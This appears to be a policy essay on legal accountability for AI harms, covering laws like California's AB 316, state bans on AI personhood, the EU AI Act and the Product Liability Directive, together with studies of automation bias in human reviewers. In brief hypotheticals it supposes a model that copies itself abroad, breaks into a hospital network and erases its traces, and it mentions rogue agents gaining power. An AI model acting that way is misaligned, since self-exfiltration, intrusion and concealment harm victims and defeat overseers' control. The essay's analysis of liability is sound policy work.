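AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that month, up from five speeches four years earlier. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly that "the danger is technology without accountability", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Trump told the same meeting that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. An agreement on red lines with a verification body would be very close to what Trump and Kratsios were rejecting.

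The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). If the model in the example had copied itself from an American company to servers in China, such a channel could help the two governments find the copies before either suspected an attack, but it would not determine who owed the hospital an explanation.

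On 24 September 2026, a year after the launch, two of the campaign's three founding groups made a more specific request. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and another organisation urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. This would be a limit on AI behaviour, the kind of red line for which it is least obvious who would be accountable if it were crossed.

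By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted by the end of the year. The accounts of Geneva, the General Assembly and the Security Council describe no new text that combines a red line with a rule on human responsibility. UNESCO's Recommendation remains the closest text with worldwide support, though it covers unacceptable uses and responsibility in separate paragraphs, and neither is binding.

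## What responsibility clauses change in courts and in practice

Some legislatures have turned the claim that machines cannot bear responsibility into rules that courts or regulators can enforce. California has removed a defence, four other American states have denied AI systems legal personality, and the European Union has imposed duties on those who build and use AI. How much these rules help victims depends mostly on what they still have to prove.

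### "The AI did it" as a defence

Air Canada's attempt to avoid blame for its chatbot failed without any special law. Jake Moffatt bought a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral in 2022 because the chatbot had told him he could claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal, in its own words, took this to imply that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

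Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this meant showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it set the damages at 650.88 Canadian dollars, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024). Interest and fees made up the rest of the 812 dollars. If Air Canada had tested the chatbot thoroughly and it had still invented a discount, Moffatt might have lost, even though nobody would have held the chatbot responsible.

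California has since written the tribunal's conclusion into law. Under AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" they are being sued over. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

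California's law barring the defence that an AI caused harm autonomously is simple, but how much it changes is less obvious. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. Defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". Two business groups had worried that the bill might keep such evidence out of court, and senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that it would not.

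Foreseeability is a large exception. Under a responsibility clause, the lift manufacturer in Matthias's example could no longer argue that the lift stranded the executive on its own, but it could still argue, as Matthias did, that nobody could have predicted the wait. In a negligence case, the same evidence will often support both arguments.

Suppose the benefits office is in California. The woman would have to show that the agency or the developer took less than ordinary care, and that this caused her to lose the rent money. The agency knew that one stop in 200 was wrong and still gave one clerk 400 cases a day, so she would have a decent argument with or without AB 316. The agency and the developer could blame each other or the clerk. The clerk is legally a person, so AB 316 does nothing to prevent a moral crumple zone.

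The law may have more effect before a trial than during one. The Senate's appropriations committee expected that removing the defence could encourage people to file suits they otherwise would not have filed, and it estimated the staff cost of a day in court at about $10,500. A defendant who can no longer spend months arguing about its software's autonomy also has one less reason to refuse a settlement.

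A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would go much further by making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that there was negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. The bill would not help the woman, because a missed rent payment falls outside its definition of catastrophic harm.

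### Laws that deny AI legal personality

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against legal personhood for AI, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Utah's 2024 law, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's law, which became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, instead clarifies that the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, hardware or any type of machine, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

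These laws do not give a victim a new claim. The woman in the benefits office would have to prove what she had to prove before, since no court was treating the agent as a person. For this reason, AI Frontiers finds that the laws have little immediate effect. The main change is that judges can no longer develop the law through their decisions to recognise an AI system as a person.

The summary of *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a report on these bills, acknowledges that human accountability is one of the sponsors' motives, along with religious belief and child safety. But it argues that barring AI from being held liable "does not sharpen corporate accountability", because the law can already hold several parties responsible. This is correct if a bill contains only the ban.

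Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, an AI system cannot bear liability, and any attempt to hold it liable is void. Responsibility for any harm the system causes falls on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether they used the system as intended or misused it. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm.

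This would spare a victim some argument about who is responsible, but the wording is risky for employees. An "owner" can be any natural person or company that operates or exercises authority over the system, and the bill does not define "user". The clerk who approves the agent's decisions could fit either term. So could the agency, and a sensible court would presumably hold it responsible instead of the clerk, but the bill does not require that.

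The bill deals better than UNESCO's ban on legal personality for AI (paragraph 68) with a developer who puts an agent into a subsidiary with $1,000 in its account. Under the bill, a victim could hold the parent company liable by showing that somebody had intentionally underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages. UNESCO's ban has no equivalent provision. Intention is hard to prove, however, and a developer would claim that it was only trying to save money. The bill would also prevent owners from escaping liability by calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

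Ohio is unlikely to enact any of this soon. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that legislators would probably miss their December deadline.

Critics of bans on AI personhood object that the bans rule out a possible way to make AI agents obey the law. AI Frontiers describes a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI agents own property and make contracts. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its own goals, so the threat of losing them might give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. But according to the article, nobody knows whether this would work, and property rights could help a rogue agent gain power. For today's victims, a rule on who pays for the harm seems much more useful than either banning or granting AI personhood.

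### Duties for named parties

Governments automated benefits offices long before AI agents existed. In 2016 Australia introduced Robodebt, which compared people's benefit records with their annual tax income to find overpayments. Constantino (2025) recounts in *Accountable AI* that its calculations were wrong and that people had to prove they owed nothing. In November 2019 the Federal Court ruled it unlawful, and the government had to return the money. Australia did not need a clause about machines to hold its government responsible, but for three years nobody had a duty to check the debts before the letters went out.

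The EU's AI Act creates duties of that kind for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Constantino argues that oversight fails unless both parties do their share, since a clerk needs both an override button and the time to press it, though some readers think that Article 14 concerns developers alone.

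If the clerk had 72 seconds for each case, that would be good evidence that the agency had not provided enough support. But the woman cannot claim compensation under the AI Act. She can complain to a regulator, which can fine the agency's supplier and, in many countries, the agency. She also has a right to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. To recover her rent, she would need to bring a claim under national law and would usually have to prove fault and causation. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

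She would also have to wait for the high-risk duties to apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to what a victim needs. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

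Kiener's crash resulted from Carol's software and Dan's tyres together. An injured pedestrian could claim from the car's manufacturer however careful Carol had been, and the manufacturer could not reduce its payment to the pedestrian on the ground that Dan's tyres had contributed. The manufacturer could still avoid liability, but it would now have to show that the state of scientific knowledge had not allowed anyone to discover the defect, and EU countries may remove this defence. The problem of unforeseeable harm therefore remains, though showing that nobody could have found the defect is harder than showing that Carol did not.

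*Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a forum post, argues that most claimants under the directive will be unable to prove causation. This seems too pessimistic. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. No one will know how readily judges will do this until they have decided some cases. The woman in the benefits office has a more basic problem, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

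Singapore has instead chosen voluntary guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, divide responsibilities among their own teams and outside suppliers, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends that they audit whether the human oversight works. Because the framework is voluntary, a victim cannot sue over a breach of it, but a lawyer could perhaps use it to argue that a careful company would have done more.

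On 19 November 2026, US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties go to the government, so they would not pay for a hospital's postponed operations. The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

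That provision would apply to the hypothetical model that copied itself and broke into a hospital's network. The developer could not defend itself by showing that it never told the model to do so. The hospital would at least have to prove that the intruder was a copy of the developer's model, which may be difficult if the copies have erased traces of their activity. The sponsors are still revising the draft, and their changes could determine whether the hospital must also prove that the developer was careless.

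| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force | The usual elements of the claim; in negligence, lack of care, causation and loss |
| State bans on AI personhood | In force in four states | The same as without the ban |
| AI Act, human oversight | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | For compensation, the elements of a claim under national law |
| Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Defect, damage and causation, but not fault |
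| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | The elements of a claim under other law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | At least that the model's action caused the harm |

### Where the drafters found their rules

AB 316 resembles the weapons principle more than most laws do. According to the Senate's analysis, it preserves "the principle that humans are responsible for the harms they cause", however autonomous their tools. But neither the law nor the analysis cites an international text. The analysis cites Moffatt, a British Columbia decision about an airline ticket, through a BBC report, and an article in an Australian law journal. The idea had clearly crossed borders, but these citations don't trace it to the weapons talks in Geneva. Baker Botts compares the law with a 1979 line from IBM that a computer can never be held accountable.

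Similarity to international texts would be especially misleading as evidence of where the bans on AI personhood came from. Idaho enacted the first in 2022, months after UNESCO's members had agreed that AI should not have legal personality, but AI Frontiers reports that the debate was mainly about opposition to environmentalism and animal rights, with AI "almost an afterthought". Tennessee's sponsors had newer worries. The House Republicans' announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentions robots appointed as chief executives and a chatbot that ran for office in Wyoming. Neither Utah's law nor Ohio's bill cites an international text. However, there is good evidence that states copied from each other, since *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found nearly identical wording in many of the bills.

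The AI Act refers to the 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's own expert group for its view of accountability, as Constantino explains. The Product Liability Directive replaces a European directive of 1985, and Singapore's framework builds on one the country introduced in 2020. So the traceable sources are mostly domestic or regional. Article 9 of the Council of Europe's treaty could change this, but governments may well satisfy it with laws like these, which they wrote for other reasons.

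### Can the responsible person do the job?

Many of these rules depend on a person checking the machine. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* argues that a duty to prevent harm makes sense only for someone who can make a difference. Experiments have tested whether human reviewers can, and the results are not encouraging.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those given sound advice. After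 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases, so the drop on the flawed ones was probably larger.

The trial directly tests the reviewer's job, which is to notice when the machine is wrong. It is small, and because it compares bad advice with good advice, it does not show that doctors do better without AI. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Many of these doctors followed the bad advice even though they had good reason to be aware of that bias.

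Experience helps people catch a machine's errors, but less than one would hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. All groups classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the inexperienced readers got 20 per cent right and the very experienced ones 46 per cent. Even very experienced radiologists were therefore a weak safeguard, and a benefits clerk has had much less training.

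Some errors are very hard for a reviewer to see. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Discrimination is usually a pattern across hundreds of decisions, and a reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time may have no way of spotting it. More time per file would not help much. The agency, rather than the individual reviewer, has to examine the totals.

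When a human and a machine both make mistakes, people tend to blame the machine less. Awad and colleagues (2020) found this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver had the main control and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine.

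The benefits office is a case of the second kind, because the agent misread the back pay and the clerk failed to notice. If the finding applies here, the public will blame the clerk more than the software or the company that sold it. The finding may not apply in court, because judges hear far more evidence than someone reading a short story about a car.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

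Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress the official's freedom to disagree, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because the promise of a human check creates a false sense of security. If something goes wrong, the blame shifts from those who chose the system to front-line staff.

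This could happen in the benefits office. Ministers might refuse to buy an agent that wrongly stops one payment in every 200, but approve it when told that a clerk makes the final decision. If the clerk then catches none of the errors, the human check has helped get the agent approved without preventing any wrongly stopped payments.

Green's remedy is to require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to give evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public would then have a chance to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

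However, there is evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in the right conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display wrong scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They were making real decisions about families and had their own information from the call and the records, whereas the clerk has only the agent's conclusion and a button.

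The design of the review matters too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that lets its staff choose the software they like best may end up with the least effective review.

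The two sides are closer than they look, since Green objects to oversight that nobody has shown to work, and the defenders have shown that some of it does. In practice they disagree about who has to produce the evidence, and Green seems right that the agency should do so before it switches the system on. As a simple test, the agency could slip 40 stops that it knows to be wrong into the clerk's queue over a month. If the clerk catches ten, the review catches a quarter of the errors. The agent proposes two wrongful stops each day, so about three would still go through every two days. If clerks with 20 minutes for each file catch 36 of the 40, only about one wrongful stop a week would get through, but the agency would need 17 clerks instead of one.
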